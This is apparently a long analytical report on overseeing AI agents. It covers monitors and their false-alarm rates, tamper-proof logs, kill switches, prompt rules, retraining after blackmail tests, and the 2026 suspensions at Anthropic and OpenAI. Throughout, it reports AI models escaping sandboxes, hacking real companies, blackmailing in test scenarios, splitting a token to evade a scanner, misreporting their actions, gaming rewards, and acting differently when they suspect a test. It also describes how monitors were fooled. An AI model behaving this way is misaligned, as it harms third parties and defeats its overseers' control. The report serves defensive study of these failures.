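Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. In August it introduced a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, the software blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

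Blocking the call prevents the immediate harm, and ending the task stops the agent from looking for another route. Mythos 5 often looked for one when Anthropic replayed part of its incident with auto mode blocking its actions. The person who receives the alert can then find out why a supposedly sealed environment had an internet connection and close that connection before the next run.

Ending the task is a severe response to a false alarm. Auto mode usually lets the agent try something else instead. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's March test, a task with 100 tool calls has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. If every alarm ended the task, the deployer would lose about a third of tasks that long to false alarms. A developer can rerun an evaluation, but an agent stopped halfway through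 a refund may have paid the customer without recording the payment. For office work, it seems better to let the agent continue after most blocks and end the task only for serious signs, such as an attempt to use an employee's password.

A monitor also needs a description of what the agent is supposed to do. Anthropic asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise and to use them to check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. For the complaints agent, the scope might list the mailbox, the customers with open orders and the largest refund the agent may offer.

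The limits of what a user authorised are harder to track when one agent passes work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so a task that no user wanted can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at the handover and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first agent.

Models can also learn to evade a monitor during training, so Anthropic modified the version it uses there to avoid encouraging this.

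Anthropic also widened its offline monitoring in August to cover most other forms of internal agent use. ai.rud.is reports that the company had previously checked every reply that included extended reasoning from some common agent software, a quarter of the high-impact tool calls from common coding agents, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. It says the hacking incidents all happened in this last category. At a rate of 0.2%, a single harmful email has a one in 500 chance of being checked. A long hacking run is more likely to be sampled, but the agent may have finished by the time anyone reads the alert.

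### A test on past incidents

Anthropic later examined three of its four incidents to see whether its monitors would have caught them. It left out the one with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It reports that the new live monitors caught the behaviour "reliably", but gives no figure. The table shows its results for auto mode and for part of its offline monitoring, which reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

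| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed it; flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, but only because the model described the harm |

Auto mode would probably have stopped two of the three models. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Auto mode brings in a person after three blocks in a row. It would have blocked the internal research model only about once in 14 actions, so three in a row would have been unlikely. Its limit of 20 blocks in a session might have stopped the run eventually, but perhaps after the model had done harm. Anthropic suspects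 that auto mode would have missed so many actions because the attack looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which its instructions tell it to allow.

The offline monitor missed the most serious incident. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, treated this as evidence that the activity was permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the same kind of reasoning in its own July incident, so this weakness may matter in more than one case.

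Removing the reasoning from what a monitor sees can cause it to miss misbehaviour. In the internal research model's incident, the monitor flagged only the reasoning passages in which the model described the harm, and nothing in the user's messages, tool calls or results. A deployer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and investigate if either raises an alarm. This would catch more misbehaviour but also produce more false alarms.

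Anthropic's classifiers for hacking requests would have blocked all three runs. But the opening instructions of such an exercise trigger them before the model has done anything, so a developer could not use them and still run the evaluation. Similarly, an email monitor that flagged every message containing a complaint would be useless to a complaints desk, because it would flag the desk's ordinary work.

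The developer tested its own monitors on incidents it had already studied. It built the live monitors after these incidents and has published no false-alarm rate for them. Independent evidence on auto mode is less favourable. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes a test by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, who wrote 128 versions of routine maintenance tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. They varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones.

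In Anthropic's own test, the miss rate for real cases was 17%. Both figures can be right, because the researchers appear to have counted every action, including kinds that auto mode allows without running its classifier, and some of their instructions were deliberately vague. A monitor's miss rate depends heavily on the work being monitored, and neither test used office email.

ai.rud.is reports that a staff member at METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways past Anthropic's offline monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have had access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors since October and may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. According to The Indian Express'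 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR's November report covers how AI speeds up Anthropic's research and is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. The November report therefore does not confirm the results of the monitor test.

### Base rates and false alarms

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how hard it is to find rare misbehaviour in a large set of records. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Those runs amount to one in about 69 million of the transcripts scanned and one in about 1.3 million of those flagged.

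The scan looked for internet access, and many transcripts contain a web address for good reasons, so the rest of the 9.2 million were not all false alarms in the usual sense. Someone or something still had to check them, which would have taken one person about 85 years of full-time work at one minute each.

A narrower search takes fewer resources, but it can miss relevant runs. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent's search and overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. The company found a fourth in August, after it had begun gathering transcripts for METR.

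When misbehaviour is rare (has a low base rate), even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 50 agents that each take 200 actions a day, or 10,000 in total. At its measured error rates, auto mode would miss 17% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 0.4% of ordinary ones, or about 40 a day. Without its slower second check, it would miss only 6.6% but wrongly flag 8.5%, or about 850 a day. The table gives the number of false alarms for each harmful action caught.

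| Harmful actions | Both checks | Fast check alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (ten a day) | 5 | 91 |
| 1 in 10,000 (one a day) | 48 | 910 |
| 1 in 100,000 (one every ten days) | 480 | 9,100 |
| 1 in 1 million (one every 100 days) | 4,800 | 91,000 |

These error rates come from programming, and nobody has published the base rate for email agents, so a deployer cannot use the table to predict its own workload. Even so, when agents behave better, each alarm is less likely to be real, while the number of alarms hardly changes. If the company's staff spent five minutes on each of the 40 daily alarms, they would need more than three hours a day. With one harmful action every ten days, they would see a genuine alarm about once every 12 days.

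People who see many false alarms may begin to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. For offline monitoring of its agents, it filters the results with additional software, and ai.rud.is reports that only about 50 cases a week reach its researchers. The filter keeps the work manageable but can also discard a real case without the researchers knowing.

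Counting interventions doesn't show whether they were justified. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team reports that auto mode denied at least one action in roughly 10% of its coding sessions. The article treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. A deployer can learn more by labelling a sample of the alarms and a random sample of actions that raised none. The random sample will rarely contain a serious case, so planted test messages are still useful for measuring how often the monitor misses one.

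### Records the agent cannot alter

Offline review and later investigation depend on reliable records. To keep the log out of the agent's reach, the software that carries out tool calls should write it and store it under an account the agent cannot use. The software should record each request before carrying it out, so that a crash or a deletion doesn't leave an action without a record.

Banks have strengthened such protections since the Hugging Face incident, according to the Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. They now separate activity records and passwords more firmly from agents. One source said institutions need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials, because its actions would otherwise appear in the records under the employee's name.

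An incident at Anthropic shows how missing logs can make an agent's misbehaviour harder to detect and explain. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the company did not log that employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic discovered them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. It believes this agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

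Logging should also keep working when someone switches off blocking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both. For nearly a year, classifiers did not block dangerous biological content in conversations with outside contractors, and the system kept no record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and a later search flagged 1,197 of them. ai.rud.is reports that all but 62 came from authorised safety testing and that the company found no worrying misuse in the 62. The case involved conversations with people rather than actions by agents, but a deployer could make the same mistake by treating blocking and logging as one feature.

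### Kill switches and backup processes

A kill switch stops an agent from outside. It has to work without the model's cooperation, because an agent may carry on after a user tells it to stop, as happened to the researcher whose agent was deleting her email. The quickest way to stop an agent is through the software that carries out its tool calls, which can immediately refuse all further requests. Withdrawing the agent's permissions at the mail provider is also necessary, but changes to Microsoft's mailbox controls can take up to two hours to take effect.

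Stopping the model may not stop a program the agent started, an email it scheduled for the next morning or work it handed to another agent. Banks are therefore reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it created. At Anthropic, stopping only the main agent might have left the agent that deleted the jobs running. A kill switch should also leave the logs intact, so wiping the agent's machine would be a poor choice.

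When a bank stops an agent, the harder problem is keeping its work going. Without a backup for an agent that screens payments for fraud, the bank would have to hold the payments or let them through unchecked. One of Reuters' sources said that banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. The source did not describe them, but a backup could be older software with fixed rules, or trained staff who take over the most urgent cases.

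Either kind of backup costs money while the agent is working properly. Staff who rarely make loan decisions by hand may also become slow at it, so a bank needs to practise the switch during normal operations. An organisation without a workable backup will hesitate to stop an agent, especially when the alarm is probably false. If the monitor can stop the agent automatically, a false alarm at night can halt loan decisions when nobody is there to restart them. A bank could instead let the monitor block individual actions automatically and have a person on call decide whether to stop the whole agent.

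### The privacy of staff email

An agent that handles a company's email reads messages from people who never chose to use it. Monitoring the agent can expose those messages further, because a live monitor may process them, a log may store them, and a colleague may read them when an alarm goes off. In the 2025 scenario, a full log of Alex's activity would have included a second copy of the emails about Johnson's affair, which the security team could have found.

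False alarms increase this intrusion. In the example with 10,000 actions a day, staff would open about 40 cases a day in which the agent had done nothing wrong, and some of those would include details of a colleague's medical leave or a complaint about a manager. A company that accepts a less precise monitor to catch more misbehaviour also exposes more innocent correspondence to its reviewers.

A monitor that reads less can help protect privacy. Auto mode's classifier ignores tool results for security reasons, but the same design would also keep most incoming email away from an office monitor. That monitor would still read any message the agent tried to send. The monitor that She and colleagues propose would need the earlier emails to check where a recipient or an amount came from, so it would have better evidence but protect privacy less.

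How long records are kept also matters. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can find attacks spread over many requests. Some customers chose its services on the condition that it would keep nothing. In September, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) described a new system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such a system might block a harmful request as it arrives, but Anthropic could not later search text it had not kept. A deployer that wanted to review past activity would have to store its own records.

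For most office agents, the log could hold a reference to each message the agent opened and the full text of anything it tried to send. An investigator could then fetch the original from the mail archive when needed, and the archive could record who had looked. This works only if the agent cannot delete archived mail, since Microsoft's permission for writing drafts also lets an agent delete messages from the mailbox. The company should also tell its staff what the agent, the monitor and the reviewers can read, because an employee who knows that an agent reads the mailbox may still not expect a colleague to read the agent's log.

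## Changing the model's instructions and training

Permissions, approval and monitoring limit the harm an agent can do, but they do not improve the model's behaviour. A deployer can try to improve it by changing the model's instructions, and a developer can try retraining the model. If either worked well enough, the deployer could give the agent wider access and spend less on the other controls. For example, the firm with the complaints mailbox could let its agent send replies without human review.

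### Prohibitions in the system prompt

The easiest change is to tell the agent what not to do. In the 2025 study, Anthropic added three rules to Alex's system prompt. The rules prohibited it from endangering people, spreading personal affairs or using them as leverage, and disclosing confidential information outside the company. Anthropic tested them on Claude Opus 4, with both a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement. Blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37%, and leaks to the rival fell from 96% to 75%. Opus 4's leak rate without the rules was higher than the 57% reported earlier because the earlier figure came from a test without the threat.

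The rule against using personal affairs as leverage described almost exactly what the model did in more than a third of runs, so vague wording is unlikely to explain the behaviour. In the study, models' reasoning often identified an action as wrong and then justified it. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, for instance, cited national security to justify breaching the contractor's confidentiality. Similar reasoning can lead a model to override an instruction in its prompt.

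The rules are still worth including, since they take a minute to write and cut blackmail by about three-fifths. Their wording matters too. Anthropic advises outside testers to use instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than claims such as "You do not have internet access". In the 2026 incidents the claim was false, and some of the models concluded that the internet they had found must be a simulation. Similarly, an email agent's instructions should include "do not write to anyone outside the company", which stays clear even if someone misconfigures the mail server.

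An explicit prohibition can work very well when it names the right target. Anthropic replayed the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, starting from when the model discovered the company. With the transcript unchanged, the model engaged with the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's own system forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read data. A firm note from the user that access was prohibited cut it to zero.

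However, whoever writes such a note has to foresee the problem, and nobody running the exercise had thought of the real company. The effect can also fade as the agent works, as it did with Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 about scope.

### A stated chance of an audit

A deployer can also tell the agent that someone may check its work. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on three models in the blackmail scenario. The system prompt stated a 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95% probability of an audit. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose, and the models referred to the probability more in their reasoning.

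The researchers warned the models that blackmail would lead to layoffs in the engineering team or to the shutdown of other agents. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their blackmail rates did not change consistently.

Even the largest fall, 49 percentage points, would leave a serious problem in a model as prone to blackmail as Claude Opus 4, whose rate would drop from 96% to 47%. The probability stated in the prompt should also be true, which limits what some deployers can say. A company whose live monitor reads every action can honestly state a high probability, but a company that reviews one action in 500 would have to state 0.2%, far below the lowest non-zero probability in the study.

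### Retraining Claude after the blackmail results

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues described how Anthropic had changed its safety training since Claude 4. They first tried training the model on situations like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competing system. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model had not used those means.

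Surprisingly, this only reduced the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%. To produce better examples, the researchers then instructed the model to think carefully about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions before training on the responses. The new examples explained why the model was refusing, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

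The most efficient method used "difficult advice" data instead of scenarios of this kind. In this data, a human user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Claude gives advice in line with its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants the model to have. The table compares the methods by the amount of training text, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

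| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Training text | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new data | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Examples that also explain the ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples that explain the ethics | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

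Most of the drop in misbehaviour came from the quality of the advice. Claude reviewed each draft answer against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no new training.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these stories, combined with the documents, reduced one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety exercises brought a smaller improvement, although the model never needed the tools.

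These methods fit the explanation that Claude 4 treated the scenario as a story and fell back on what it had read about AIs. They also help show why a prohibition in the prompt, which covers only one act, is weaker than good training. The advice data gives the model practice in weighing a goal against other people's interests, which it can apply in situations nobody listed.

### The scores of the retrained models

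Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test, never blackmailing anyone. Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, so the scores of later models, starting with Claude Opus 4.5, are better evidence that the training generalises beyond such scenarios.

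Training a model directly on a test can make the test useless as a warning. In the experiments, it lowered the blackmail rate without improving results on a broader automated assessment. A developer who trained this way might conclude that the model was safe when it had only learned to handle one kind of scenario. Training on the advice data did improve the broader results.

There are other reasons to be cautious about a perfect score. The experimental models were trained on text collected before Anthropic published the study, so their training data could not have included descriptions of Alex, but later models' data may have. Haiku 4.5's score is also hard to interpret because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests.

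Anthropic's follow-up study looks beyond the original scenarios to misbehaviour such as altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person to act on the model's behalf. An office agent has many more chances to falsify a record than to blackmail an executive.

The agent's name may also affect its behaviour. In a test of research sabotage, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the other names weakened the link to the character the model learned in safety training. Many deployers name their agents after the company or the job, so they should test each agent under the name it will use in deployment.

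### Training that makes behaviour worse

Training a model to complete tasks can undermine its safety training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many practice tasks, and software rewards the attempts that appear to succeed. If a flaw in a task lets the model score well by cheating, the training rewards cheating. Anthropic believes that such flaws contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of exploiting its rewards. In April it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for cheating, broken instructions or other faults.

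To see what happens without this checking, Anthropic trained a Claude Opus model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs. None of the eight released models Anthropic tested did so. The experiment shows that training on flawed tasks can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents.

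Claude Mythos 5 is an example of how commercial pressure can weaken safety training. Anthropic had prepared some practice tasks that the model could not legitimately complete and that rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained one version of the model with these tasks, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs.

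Anthropic now thinks removing those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Mythos 5 lacked a willingness to stop when it published malicious code, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

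### Models from other developers

Outside tests of newer models show that some models other than Claude also have low blackmail rates, though the tests do not isolate the effect of retraining. *TrustMI* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario on six models that anyone can download. When the models were given an explicit goal and threatened with replacement, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B blackmailed in 76% of runs, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, two Llama models from Meta and two OLMo models never did. The margins of error imply about 25 runs for each model, so a model that never blackmailed in the test could still have a true rate of up to about 13%.

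A blackmail rate of zero can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the scheme. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 15% on a separate measure of how well models complete harmless tasks. Weakness does not explain every zero, though, because Qwen 3.5 9B scored about 68% on the same measure and still blackmailed nobody. But a deployer who switched from that model to the larger Qwen model in the same family to get better work would have gone from no blackmail to a great deal of it.

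*TrustMI* also tested a method that adjusts how much a model trusts its user while the model is running, without retraining. The larger Qwen model's blackmail rate ranged from 8% to 92% depending on the setting. The rate did not rise steadily with the setting, so the method is hard to rely on for now.

### The gap between tests and use

A model that detects a test may behave differently in real work. In 2025 Anthropic added a notice to the blackmail prompt telling Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model classified the situation as real in 21.4% and as a test in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as a test.

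The model seems to behave well when it thinks someone is watching, and if so, the usual tests understate the danger. But Anthropic did not control what the model concluded, and whatever made the model cautious in a given run may also have made it suspect a test. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* offers a more direct comparison, because in one condition it told the models that the scenario was an evaluation. Claude Opus 4 hardly changed its behaviour, DeepSeek-R1 improved somewhat, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved as much as it did when told there was a high chance of an audit. For Opus 4, belief in a test therefore probably explains less of the gap than the two percentages suggest.

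The 2026 incidents show the opposite pattern. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its hacking incidents in a simulation, the models took severely harmful actions only when their output described something about the situation as fake. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. A model that believes nothing is real can therefore lose its restraint, which is dangerous if the model is wrong.

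Severely harmful actions in this test included faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. In a separate test, Anthropic gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without getting past their sandbox limits. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempted escape during other computer work |
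|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

The rate of severely harmful actions in the hacking exercise fell from about 80% in Mythos 5 to about 30% in Anthropic's newest models, which Anthropic presents as an improvement. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The test for attempted escapes shows clearer progress over time. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in that test, but this success did not carry over to the hacking exercise, where it took a severely harmful action in a third of runs.

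These percentages do not measure how often the models misbehave in use. Another model ran each scenario and tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates. The tested models were also right that the environment was simulated. Anthropic does not know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear limits, and it warns against relying on the exact order of the models. Opus 4.7's 22% is still a useful warning, because the same model had attacked a real company in four runs.

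More realistic tests can reveal different misbehaviour. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make automated audits more realistic. In these audits, one model invents a situation and plays everyone in it while the model being tested responds. The researchers had the tested model criticise each step of the audit and choose the version that looked most like real use. They then asked it whether the finished audit or a record of real use looked more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the ordinary audits 10% of the time and the improved ones 26% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share rose only from 2% to 7%, so it could still nearly always tell them apart.

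In the realistic audits, concerning behaviour increased in both Claude models and in Gemini 3.5 Flash, but decreased in GPT-5.5. Many of GPT-5.5's worst results in ordinary audits were drastic acts nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits applied less pressure and included a person GPT-5.5 could contact, and it raised its concerns with them. This partly supports critics of the 2025 study, who objected that Anthropic had removed Alex's honest options.

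Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused obviously harmful requests but more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it had not performed and skipped required approvals during long tasks. An office is more likely to encounter these failures than blackmail, and a deployer who looked only at a blackmail score would miss them.

### Using test results to set permissions

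A low rate of misbehaviour on a relevant test is a good reason to choose one model over another for the same job with the same permissions. It can also justify giving the agent more freedom where mistakes are easy to find and reverse. For example, if a model sorts complaints correctly in a realistic trial, the firm could let it label messages and update its own notes unattended.

Test runs without blackmail are weak grounds for letting an agent read the whole company's email and send messages unchecked. Even after 100 such runs, the true rate of blackmail could still be about 3%. If an agent with that rate met a comparable situation once a month, the chance of at least one blackmail attempt in a year would be about 31%. Such situations are probably far rarer in most offices, but nobody has measured how often they occur. The deployer can more reliably estimate the harm that a single bad message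 from the company's email would do.

Anthropic pointed out in July that the models in its hacking incidents had their normal safety training. With the other safeguards off and the internet connection open, little except the models' own judgement could stop them from accessing outside systems. A deployer who removes access limits because a model tests well relies on its judgement in a similar way, although an agent doing office work has much less reason to attack anyone.

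Permissions also need review whenever the model changes. A supplier's newer or more capable model may behave worse than the one it replaces, as Mythos 5 did in the hacking exercise. Before an upgrade, the deployer can run both models with the same system prompt, tools and agent name on copies of its own difficult cases. For the complaints agent, these might include an order record that will not load, a customer who asks for someone else's address and a refund above the agent's limit. At first, the new model should have only the access these cases require. If it does well, the firm could let it send routine acknowledgements to customers with open orders and still require a person's approval for everything else. Good test results would not justify giving the agent access to the directors' mail.

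## Suspending a model or a tool, and restoring access

When an agent misbehaves, the people in charge of it must decide how much access to remove and what would justify restoring it. A kill switch stops the agent's current activity, while a suspension prevents it from starting again until someone allows it.

Suppose the complaints agent sends one customer's address to another. The firm could withdraw the sending tool and leave the agent to write drafts, take it off complaints that involve personal details, or stop using the model for every job. The right choice depends on the cause, which nobody knows at first. If the agent mixed up two order records, the problem may be limited to that job, but if the model ignored a rule in its instructions, every agent using that model could do the same. It is therefore safer to suspend more than seems necessary, then narrow the suspension as the firm learns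 what happened.

Before any incident, the firm can list the events that trigger a suspension, let anyone on call order one, and reserve the decision to restore access for someone whose own targets don't depend on the agent's output. Restoring access should require more evidence than suspending it, because a mistaken suspension usually loses some hours of work, while a mistaken restoration can let the agent repeat the harm. The agent can then regain access in stages, first writing drafts only, then sending replies that a person has approved, and finally sending routine acknowledgements without approval.

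### The suspensions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended models or activities in 2026, with very different scopes.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | How it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running agent, disclosed in July | Evasion of controls during internal use | All internal use of one model | Limited access with a new monitor |
| OpenAI, July and August | Hugging Face attack; a new model's hacking skills | Research runs with risky tools; some training | One type of work at a time |
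| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Tool use by its most capable models | Resumed after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in tests of authorised scope | Planned public release | Still held back in November |
| Anthropic's hacking evaluations | Incidents disclosed in July | Outside tests of unreleased models; briefly, internal tests | Internal and outside tests resumed under new conditions |
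| Anthropic's practice tasks for training | Same | Higher-risk tasks, for several weeks | Most resumed; some stayed paused |

### OpenAI's long-running agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest account of a suspension from trigger to return. It concerns an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. A limited group of employees was using the model under monitoring when it misbehaved in ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task's public rules said to submit them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the public rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and published its work. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model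 split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running, so that the scanner never detected the whole token.

OpenAI suspended all internal use of the model. A narrower response, such as blocking GitHub, would not have fixed the main problem, the model's persistence, which appeared in both cases even though they involved different tools.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and prompt the user to decide whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several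 weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

Replaying the original failures is a good test for restoring access because it shows fairly directly whether the new safeguards would have stopped them. But OpenAI published no counts, and it notes that a model won't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. Its severity ratings also look lenient. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines. It also tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. In another case, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran. These actions did little harm partly because they failed. A deployer deciding whether to restore access should rate an attempt by what it would have done if it had succeeded.

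The new safeguards also covered only one way of using the model. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same month that agents in its hacking evaluations broke into Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had focused on internal use and major training runs and did not cover every run that used tools.

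### OpenAI's August and September pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through a tool. It soon provided a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately. Safety research was among the first to move to the new, more secure environments. By mid-August, many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking skills, were still waiting.

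OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August. Starting small limits the damage if something goes wrong, but some behaviour may appear only in a larger run. As tbreak points out, the pause applied to training, so customers could still use OpenAI's released models.

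In August OpenAI also adopted a rule that makes suspension the default after a serious alarm. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches.

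By November OpenAI could apply such a decision to a single job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that gives each research job its own number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, Control Room checks whether the job's number still has permission. Once someone orders a stop, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all research jobs lose access to the models.

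Most of the delay in suspending a model comes before the order to suspend it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide what to do. If both steps take the full time, an agent can keep working for about an hour, which is how long the earlier model took to find the weakness in its sandbox.

The September pause was broader, although its trigger was less serious than the July attack. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Press Trust of India, quoting OpenAI, reported that the company had decided to pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models that involved tools, "defined broadly". After two containment failures in one summer, OpenAI had reason to suspect the environment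 its research jobs shared, and stopping only the affected run would have left the others exposed.

The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new approach of training and testing models offline. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training.

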